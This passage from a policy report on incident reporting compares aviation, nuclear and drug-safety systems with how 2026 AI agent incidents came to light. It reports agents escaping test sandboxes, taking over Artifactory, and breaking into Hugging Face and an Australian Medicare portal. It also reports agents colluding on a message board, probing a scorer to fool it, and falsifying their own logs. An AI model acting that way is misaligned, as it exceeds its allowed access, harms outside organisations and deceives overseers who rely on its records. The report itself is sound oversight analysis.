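Nuclear power also had a warning that did not reach the operators who needed it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the state of the reactor and shut off emergency cooling water, but they found the open valve before it did serious damage. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw the danger and urged the company to send its customers new instructions. The operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, never got them. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open there too. The operators cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

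The accident led to changes in the reports that plants send to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. Under the NRC's long-standing rules, a company that runs a plant must telephone within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various less serious events. For many events it must also send a written report, usually within 60 days, that gives the cause, the consequences for safety, its planned corrections and any similar events it has had before. It must also report near misses, such as a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working when needed. The written report took its modern form under a rule that came into effect in January 1984.

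Companies do not report anonymously, and the NRC publishes most of the reports. But it treats violations more leniently if the company found and fixed them itself, and federal law forbids employers to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns. NRC staff study the reports for problems that other plants could have. They can send every plant an information notice, which needs no reply, or a bulletin, which companies must answer in writing. The NRC can also make lasting requirements by issuing orders or amending its regulations.

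In December 1979 the utilities set up a second channel themselves, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and plants have since used it to exchange accounts of what went wrong. INPO's staff pick out the significant events and send recommendations to all the plants. Its teams visit each plant regularly and check, among other things, whether it has acted on them. INPO cannot fine anyone, but its ratings go to the companies' top executives and affect the companies' insurance premiums. The utilities also have an interest in each other's safety, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them.

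The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak freely. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how well INPO works, and a standards body outside the industry would learn only what INPO or its members decided to share.

### Drugs and medical devices

In American medicine, the main legal duty to report falls on manufacturers. A drug company that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the drug's label must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. Device makers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. Doctors, nurses and patients can report drug reactions to the FDA or the manufacturer, but usually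 do not have to.

The FDA withholds the names of patients and of people who report voluntarily, and a manufacturer's report does not count as an admission that its product caused the harm. Unlike NASA, the FDA both analyses the reports and enforces the rules. If its staff conclude that a drug is causing harm, it can require a new warning on the label, restrict the drug's use or seek to withdraw it. Most of these measures apply to one product or a group of similar ones. If the problem is in a method that many products share, someone still has to report it to the committee that writes the relevant standard.

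Mandatory reports also depend on the manufacturer's judgment. When a doctor tells a company about a failed device, the company decides whether the failure was serious enough to report. A company can also keep important facts from its regulator, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX and Cruise did with its driverless cars.

Clinicians can sometimes fix a problem without waiting for a regulator. *The Anesthesia Incident Reporting System (AIRS)*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), describes how voluntary reports from anaesthetists drew attention to a complication of ERCP, an endoscopic procedure on the bile and pancreatic ducts. Doctors now commonly use carbon dioxide to inflate the area, which reduces the risk. APSF thinks the profession might have taken much longer to recognise the problem without the first reports.

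### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions. For each study, they calculated the share of these reactions that the local, regional or national reporting system had missed. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

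The evidence is mixed on whether doctors are more likely to report serious reactions. In five of the ten studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Another 19 studies looked at specific pairings of a drug and a serious reaction, and their median was 85%.

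These numbers are old, and the studies used a wide variety of methods. Hazell and Shakir called for research on whether internet forms and direct reports from patients would help. The figure for a drug today could be quite different from 94%, but most reactions still go unreported unless reporting has improved enormously.

Hospitals' internal reporting systems also miss many events. ASHRM's *Patient Safety Tip Sheet* (2021), from an American association of healthcare risk managers, notes that reports captured only a small percentage of the events found by reviewing medical records and observing care directly. The reports may not reliably capture serious events either.

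Reporting can also vary a great deal within one hospital. *Reporting of Adverse Drug Events* compared two channels for reporting drug errors and found that one typically held 7.8 times as many reports as the other. Across nursing units, the ratio ranged from 0 to 157. A manager who checked only one channel could easily have mistaken a unit that reported through the other for a safe one.

There is no comparable percentage for ASRS. The FAA says only that the reports cover some of the events people could have reported, and that willingness to report differs considerably between parts of the aviation community.

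### Why a count of reports is not an incident rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

A regulator usually wants to know the second of these, the incident rate, but cannot work it out from the reports without the other two. Suppose a regulator receives 60 reports of liver damage from a new drug. There were about 330 cases if doctors report 18% of them, but 3,000 if they report 2%, and both percentages are within the normal range that Hazell and Shakir found. The regulator also needs to know how many people took the drug, because 3,000 cases among 30,000 patients would be a disaster, while the same number among 30 million might not be.

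The calculation also assumes one report per incident, but several people may report the same event. NASA's analysts therefore match reports before entering them in the database.

Trends in the number of incident reports can be misleading. Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, not because flying had become that much safer. By 2023 the number had risen to 106,087. NASA called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but much of the increase probably came from the return of air traffic, and the total was still slightly below 2019's.

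Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, an industry foundation, covers a programme in which employees of business and charter operators report safety problems. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggests that the season, better compliance and training could explain the fall, but acknowledges that people may just have been reporting less. APSF is less careful about the ERCP complication. It concedes that a voluntary system cannot completely determine how often something happens, but still takes the small number of reports over the past ten years as a sign that the complication may have become rarer. Doctors may also have stopped reporting it once it was well known.

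Drug regulators can partly work around not knowing the number of patients by comparing reports about one drug with reports about all others. If 40 of the 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, and so do 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs, the odds are 40 to 960 for the drug and 1,000 to 99,000 for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of about 4.1, which would be a good reason to investigate. But the ratio does not measure risk, because a news story about the drug could raise it without any more cases of liver failure.

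Nuclear regulators are in a better position because the number of reactors and the hours they run are public, and events such as emergency shutdowns are hard to hide. The NRC can therefore calculate fairly reliable rates for some kinds of event. For some of the more worrying ones, its staff also estimate how likely core damage would have been if other equipment had failed as well, so they can rank near misses by how close they came to disaster.

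The FAA advises against using ASRS data for trends, but considers it very effective for identifying hazards. One credible report is enough to show that a chart is wrong, but not that a problem is "sufficiently pervasive", as the FASB's agenda test requires. A standards body with a similar test would need usage figures as well as reports, and in AI usually only the developer knows how many tasks its agents have run.

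### What makes people report

In *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Hooey (2021), who directed the system at the time, listed the features she considered important. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, reporters have strong legal protection, and an independent organisation runs the system. Aviation experts read the reports, warnings go out quickly, and the public can search the results. Her opinion draws on long experience with a heavily used system, but it does not show which features are necessary.

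The best evidence is for protecting people who report incidents. The FAA's own reporting programme got little response in 1975, while NASA's averaged about 400 reports a month from its early days. Both programmes covered the same industry and main risks, so the new arrangements probably made a large difference. But the FAA brought in NASA, made its promises to reporters and won over the pilots' and controllers' organisations at about the same time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

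Later events suggest that protection can be limited without ruining the system. Critics of the 1979 proposal warned that people would stop reporting if immunity ended, but the number of reports kept growing after the compromise reduced immunity, reaching about 32,000 a year by 1997. Some protection does seem to encourage reporting, since AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that pilots often file to avoid a penalty. This also skews what gets reported, because a pilot who has broken a rule has more reason to file than one who has only noticed a confusing sign.

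In medicine, fear of punishment is only part of the reason for under-reporting. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023) that their 2009 review found a strong relationship between under-reporting and what health professionals know and believe about reporting. This correlation does not prove that training would increase reporting, but legal immunity will do little to encourage reports from doctors who do not realise that a reaction is worth reporting.

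The case for separating the body that analyzes reports from the one that enforces the rules also rests mainly on the FAA's failure in 1975. Separation is not always necessary, since in nuclear power the NRC gets reports from the companies it can punish. But those companies must report by law, and the NRC's own inspectors at the plants might well find the problems anyway. Separation probably matters most for voluntary reports of mistakes that nobody else would discover.

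Confidentiality also has drawbacks. American airlines run their own reporting programmes, in which the FAA takes part but has no direct access to the full set of reports. This has limited its ability to analyse problems across the country, according to *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. An intermediary can help by removing the names and sharing the rest. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, recommended that professional organisations collect anonymised information on AI risks from industry in this way.

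The argument for including near misses comes from cases such as Dulles and Davis-Besse, in which an almost identical event came before the disaster. People chose these cases with hindsight, and nobody counts the near misses that led to nothing. But reporting a near miss takes little effort compared with the harm a crash does, so a reporting system can be worthwhile even if it produces many false alarms. Somebody still has to act on the reports, and NLR found that some of the committees that review airline reports held back a recommendation until enough reports had accumulated or a high-profile event had occurred.

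The evidence for sorting incident reports into common categories is mostly expert opinion. Without such categories, an analyst would struggle to notice that two airlines had described the same fault in different words. Billings, however, thought the value of incident reports lay in careful study of the narratives rather than in counting events, and NASA's form still has a large space for the reporter's account. A form with only tick boxes would be easier to process, but it would tend to miss problems its designers had not thought of.

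There is little direct evidence that feedback leads to more reports. ASRS publishes extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, and airports and FAA offices regularly reply to NASA's alerts, so reporters can see that somebody reads what they send. A lack of feedback may reduce support for reporting. After the near-collision study in the 1960s and early 1970s, pilots believed that the FAA had not shared the results with them, and many of their organisations opposed the FAA's next reporting programme.

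## What AI developers know, and how the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

When an AI agent breaks its limits during a training run, often nobody outside the company sees it, whereas both crews and the air traffic controller may see a near-collision between two aircraft. An employee has to find the record of the AI incident among millions, recognise the problem and persuade the company to disclose it.

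### The records that developers hold

Training data usually means the books and web pages a model learns from, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of this material. Australia's planned standards may not go that far. Piper Alderman notes that the government's November announcement did not mention training data, although one of its departments had suggested a disclosure rule. For agents, records of the tasks a developer sets during training and the behaviour it rewards are more revealing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it broke in, copied the original and was rewarded. To write requirements for training agents, a committee would need to know how often this happens and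 which checks catch it. Outsiders learned of this example only because OpenAI was explaining a serious breach.

Developers also test their models with and without safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Results without safeguards suggest what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the difference between the two sets indicates how much protection the safeguards provide. A standards body would need both sets to decide which safeguards to require. Developers generally publish selected results when they release a model. Governments get somewhat more, but the laws in California and New York require confidential summaries of the risks, not the evaluation data, as Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

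The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test. Both the developer and the public could therefore miss dangerous capabilities, even with the full test results.

The public hears less about failed tests, because a model that fails badly may never be released. GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which had proved adept at lying to users during testing. OpenAI would have had little reason to explain itself if it had never planned to release the model. Information about failed tests would help a committee decide which results should stop a release, which is hard to judge from the models that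 passed.

Usage logs record what people asked a model to do and what it did. Like drug regulators, a standards body would need the total number of uses to turn a count of incidents into a rate, and the logs could supply it. Developers have good reasons not to publish the logs, which contain customers' conversations and business secrets, but these reasons apply less to counts of tasks and incidents. Prosecutors can demand company records after an incident becomes known, as Alabama's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026, but this does not help anyone discover the incident.

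Near misses may be the most useful records for a standards body, and OpenAI had several in the spring and early summer of 2026. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes an agent that could not finish a training task on 8 May because it needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory and shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day.

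A committee could learn a lot from this about who should have the power to stop a test, and what evidence should oblige them to use it. But the only outside organisation OpenAI says it contacted at the time was JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw on 6 July. Software companies have a well-established custom of reporting flaws to each other, but there is no equally established custom for reporting the behaviour of the agents that found the flaw.

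### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper use the term "internal deployment" for AI systems available only to the developer's staff. These systems often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some are "helpful-only" models, which try to comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or start training runs. A standards body has to decide whether its requirements should apply as soon as staff start using such a system or only when customers get it.

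It would have little information to go on. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine a public model, while an internal one has no such audience. Kwon and Casper compared the rules that legislators in the EU, California, New York and the US Congress had adopted or proposed by January 2026:

- The EU requires a detailed report when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal one, the main document is the company's general safety framework, although developers must report serious incidents throughout a model's life.
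- California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent check.
- A federal bill would let officials request a company's code, data and models, but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

Kwon and Casper call this problem circular because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel developers to disclose. Nuclear regulators avoid it by stationing inspectors at plants and giving them access to monitoring data. No inspectors have this role at AI companies under any of these rules.

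The study goes a little too far when it says that internal deployment produces no external signals. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype used by only a small number of OpenAI employees. Outsiders still noticed the attack because Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems, but they could not tell where it had come from.

### A timeline of the incidents

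In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken out of test environments, and some of these models reached live systems. The table shows the time from the start of each event to the developer's discovery, from discovery to the first notice to the affected organisation, and from that notice to publication. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Case | Event | Noticed first by | Developer knew | Affected party told | Made public | Lags |
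|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days, then 0, then 1 to OpenAI's own statement |
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | 53 days, then 30, then 14 |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the first event to publication |
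| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August | Unclear |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear |

### Hugging Face finds an attacker it cannot name

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, when agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. The blogger Dubach, citing Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July.

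Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with software that uses AI to separate real threats from routine security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model with no restrictions, but both suggestions were wrong. A standards committee that read the disclosure that week could easily have concluded that it needed to deal with criminals misusing AI, when the real issue was how developers contain their own tests.

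OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems. The activity seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they could identify the attacker only by sharing what they had found.

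OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. A week later it added that its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack without Hugging Face, since the alert on 19 July came from its own tool and led its staff to the stolen credentials. But by then the attack had been over for six days, and OpenAI had investigated two earlier alerts without realizing how much its agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face had far less information about the agents but had stopped them on its own systems within days.

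### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June, OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. An Australian government health institute's site blocked its access to some data, so the agent broke into an old statistics portal and copied non-public statistics and internal files. The portal was run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government believes the agent did not reach any personal data.

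OpenAI had a record of the break-in from the day it happened, but nobody had read it, and the company didn't notice the break-in for nearly two months. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, during a review of what the company's models had done in training. The review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages from the Australian government.

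OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the agency, and did so in an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an address where members of the public can report flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. Its security staff began by verifying the flaw, as they would after any tip from a researcher. The Prime Minister's office did not hear for nine days. If OpenAI had written in the subject line that an AI agent had broken into a government system, staff might well have passed the email on faster.

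Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notification, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at that point.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September and warned that the incident might have affected other government systems (The Queenslander, *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). That is fair, but the government also contributed to the delay. The announcement came 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for the first 53 days, then took another 30 to tell anyone in Australia, and the government had the message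 for the last 14. A reporting deadline that started when the developer discovered an incident would have shortened only the 30 days OpenAI took to report it.

OpenAI says it now monitors its models in real time during tests. Its chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the monitoring had allowed the company to notify New South Wales within 48 hours about another case, in which an agent got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office. If so, better detection made disclosure considerably faster.

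The public knows the Medicare timeline in such detail because the affected organisation was a government agency. A senator asked for the correspondence, and on 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of it, including messages in which government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A private company could have kept its correspondence secret.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

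Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Axios reported in August that Meta had also admitted that a model had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, and that both admissions came in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Fladgate lists Google among the developers that confirmed containment failures in September.

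The order of events suggests that the attack on Hugging Face led other developers to check their own records, or made it easier for them to admit what they already knew. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee that after the attack, the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot repeat the search, and its value depends on what Anthropic looked for. OpenAI's review also took place within weeks of the attack, and without it the Medicare breach might still be unnoticed in the logs. One company's good security monitoring may be indirectly responsible for much of what the public now knows.

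### What METR was allowed to investigate

OpenAI brought in outside researchers to study the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the closest thing the field has to an accident investigation.

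OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of runs, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors that ExploitGym's designers had not noticed. These agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.

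Giving outside researchers access changed the explanation of the incident. In July, Forlini had reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters to a standards committee because keeping the answers away from a model would not have removed the main reason for the attack, whereas checking for impossible tasks might have weakened it.

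The researchers also found that agents had tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, in which the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. Anyone who relies on a developer's logs, including the developer, therefore needs some assurance that the agents have not altered them.

The investigation covered little about disclosure because OpenAI's terms excluded it. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the warning signs in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. The terms also excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to fix. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. So nobody independent has established why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June, or whether OpenAI could have connected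 its agents to Hugging Face sooner. The dates in OpenAI's report remain its own account, although Hugging Face can confirm some of them.

The terms also gave OpenAI the right to remove any non-public information, except for a general description of the scope and conditions. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed the researchers to quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. Wijk and colleagues say that apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth for the analysis. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

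OpenAI was generous in some ways. The researchers had planned to spend two days at its offices, but when they pointed out gaps in the first sets of data, the company invited them back twice and gave them more data. The researchers say this greatly improved the report. But they had no power to demand anything, so the gaps could have remained if OpenAI had been less cooperative.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the restrictions. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the access that the NTSB has after air accidents and full control over what it publishes. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter wanted the law to make them accept investigations of severe incidents. METR itself has called for broader inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent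 root cause investigations*. It wants them to determine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, and thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner, and the six days at OpenAI were a good start on one.

### Australia's Rapid Review

The Australian government ordered a review of the Medicare case in September, led by the Prime Minister's department. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them, and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. That criticism is understandable, but OpenAI seems to have broken no rule by waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament that notifying anyone was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.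 Both said they would welcome a law that required it.

The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time, and the government's planned law now includes this. The reports would cover break-ins by agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. This is broader than the usual duty to report a data breach. A rule about personal data alone might not have covered the Medicare incident, because the agent seems to have taken none.

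The review also suggested exploring legal protection for companies that report AI incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules for cyber incidents. Those rules restrict how the authorities can use information that a company volunteers. As in aviation, the aim is to reduce the risk of reporting honestly, though the protection would go to companies with lawyers and public relations staff rather than to individual pilots. The review also recommended considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct.

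Australian police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty, and Albanese described the break-in as minor. The case got a government review more because of who the victim was and how long the company stayed silent than because of the damage. A similar break-in at a small business might have attracted no official attention.

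### Tens of thousands of incidents

The known cases may be a tiny fraction of the total. Fladgate, a law firm, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Fladgate does not break this number down by company or severity, or give the period it covers. The behaviour it lists ranges from escaping a sandbox to "self-prompting", in which a model gives itself instructions, so the number is not a count of break-ins, and many of the incidents may have harmed nobody.

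The number also depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face was a single event to the company, but it was about 700 incidents if each participating agent counts separately and more than 17,000 if each recorded action does. If each action counts, two attacks of that size would produce "tens of thousands" of incidents. A standards body would need to know the developers' definition before it could use the figure, and two developers might well use different definitions.

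Even if only one in a thousand of these incidents involved an outside organisation's systems, there would be at least 20 such cases, more than the public has heard about in any detail. That fraction is invented for illustration, and only the two companies could give the real one.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The Hugging Face incident is the only one of the five cases in the table that someone outside the developer clearly noticed first. In the Medicare case, OpenAI noticed first. These cases don't show how often outsiders detect such incidents, because an incident becomes public only if the victim notices it and speaks up, the developer finds it and discloses it, or someone leaks it. Incidents are missing from every list when the victim has weak monitoring and the developer keeps quiet.

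The public record can make victims seem better at detecting rogue agents than they are. Suppose that agents break into 100 organisations. Ten victims notice and announce it. The developers eventually find the other 90 break-ins and disclose ten of them. Victims would have noticed only 10% of all the break-ins, but half of the 20 that the public knows about.

The known victims are also unusual. Hugging Face is a technology company with AI-assisted security, and the Australian government can call a parliamentary inquiry, but a small business such as a dentist's office has neither resource. The disclosures came in quick succession after July, when developers were searching their records and journalists were asking questions, so the summer increase in reported cases does not show that agents suddenly became more dangerous.

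It would be wrong to rank developers by how many incidents they have disclosed. OpenAI accounts for most of the detailed cases, but it has also published a long technical report and let outsiders read its transcripts. A developer with no disclosed incidents may have searched less thoroughly.

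## How dependence on developers distorts what a standards body sees

Developers hold most of the evidence a standards committee needs, and they have a stake in the rules it writes. The incidents the committee doesn't know about are therefore unlikely to be missing at random, which makes the known ones more misleading. A developer can withhold facts, report selected results, choose what to measure, frame its findings, delay them, or send more detail than the committee can read. Some of these distortions can happen without bad intent.

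### Withholding

Regulators depended on firms for information long before AI. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analysed this dependence as a strategic game. Firms learn about their products' risks from their own tests, from customer and worker complaints, and from running production. Tobacco companies knew the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical companies knew the dangers of vinyl chloride, decades before governments did.

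A legal power to demand information has limits. An American agency has this power only where Congress has granted it, and a firm can fight a demand in court for a long time. The agency also has to know what to ask for, because firms that answer a formal demand rarely volunteer anything more. In the 1990s, FDA chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times for evidence that cigarette makers were adding nicotine to their products, and found nothing useful. The agency learned far more from people inside the industry, one of whom confirmed that nicotine-free tobacco was technically possible. Private standards bodies usually have no power to demand information, and few have laboratories.

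Firms also share an interest in withholding information, because one firm's disclosure can lead to stricter rules for all of them. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which two firms each decide whether to tell a regulator what they know. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B stays silent | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
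| **A discloses** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If each firm expects the other to keep quiet, both do, because each gets 10 by keeping quiet and only 8 by disclosing alone. Suppose instead that new rules would hurt B less than A, so that B would get 11 by disclosing alone, and if both disclosed, B would get 6 and A only 4. Whatever A does, B is then better off disclosing, since it gets 11 instead of 10 if A keeps quiet and 6 instead of 0 if A discloses. A expects B to disclose and does so too, because 4 is better than 0.

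Something like this happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on CFCs, the propellant gases that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson used CFCs in only a small fraction of its sprays and had developed a water-based alternative twenty years earlier. Its announcement that it would stop using CFCs showed the government that a ban was feasible. An AI developer unusually good at containing its agents might likewise gain from a strict containment standard, and so might tell a committee what it knows about failures.

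But a firm that breaks with the rest of its industry may face retaliation. A former executive of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that other industry leaders attacked his firm after it cooperated with regulators, and that competitors occasionally tried to delay its new buildings. Employees who speak up can lose their jobs and struggle to find work elsewhere in the industry. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so rivals could probably guess who had told a committee about a particular problem.

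When a developer withholds a fact, a regulator can leave out a requirement that depends on it, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. A system called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down to prevent a stall. An FAA group set the training requirements for pilots flying the MAX at U.S. airlines. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived this group about the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. The Gate's *Boeing charged with 737 Max airplane fraud conspiracy* quotes the department as saying that the FAA then deleted all information about MCAS from its final report in July 2017, so the airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention it either.

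Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people, and investigators found that a malfunction of MCAS led to both crashes, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Boeing admitted the deception in January 2021 and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to its airline customers and $500 million to the victims' families and other beneficiaries. The FAA had based its training decision on "incomplete and inaccurate information", according to the settlement, as quoted by Courthouse News, though this does not prove that better training would have prevented the crashes.

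The FAA had far more power over Boeing than any standards body has over an AI developer, and deceiving it was a crime, but its group still could not write a requirement about something it did not know. The admission concerned only two employees, so a committee may get a false picture from the people it deals with even if their company's leaders never decided to mislead anyone.

### Selective reporting

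A firm can mislead a regulator about an event even if it discloses part of it. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined 500k for filing false report about driverless car dragging SF* (2024).

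Cruise reported the crash to the US road safety agency, as required, but left out the dragging. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to Claims Journal (2024).

The omission changed what anyone could learn from the crash. Without the dragging, it looks like an accident that a human driver caused and a driverless car was caught up in. A standards committee might reasonably have concluded that it needed no new rule, or perhaps one about avoiding people who suddenly appear in the road. But the dragging raises a different issue, which is what a car should check before it moves again after hitting someone. The dragging was the software's mistake alone, and it happened after the human driver had gone.

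A legal duty to report did not stop Cruise from filing a false report, since the company decided what to put in it. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating internally afterwards and offering to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. Such credit gives firms a reason to correct a false report, but the correction comes too late to help a committee that has already relied on the original.

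### The choice of what to measure

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace has lower lifetime costs. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose it, and a chart of breakdowns might have favoured another furnace. AI developers can similarly choose which evaluation results to share, and they can also decide not to run a test at all. Coglianese and colleagues point out that firms have little reason to study a problem if the results would lead to pressure for expensive changes.

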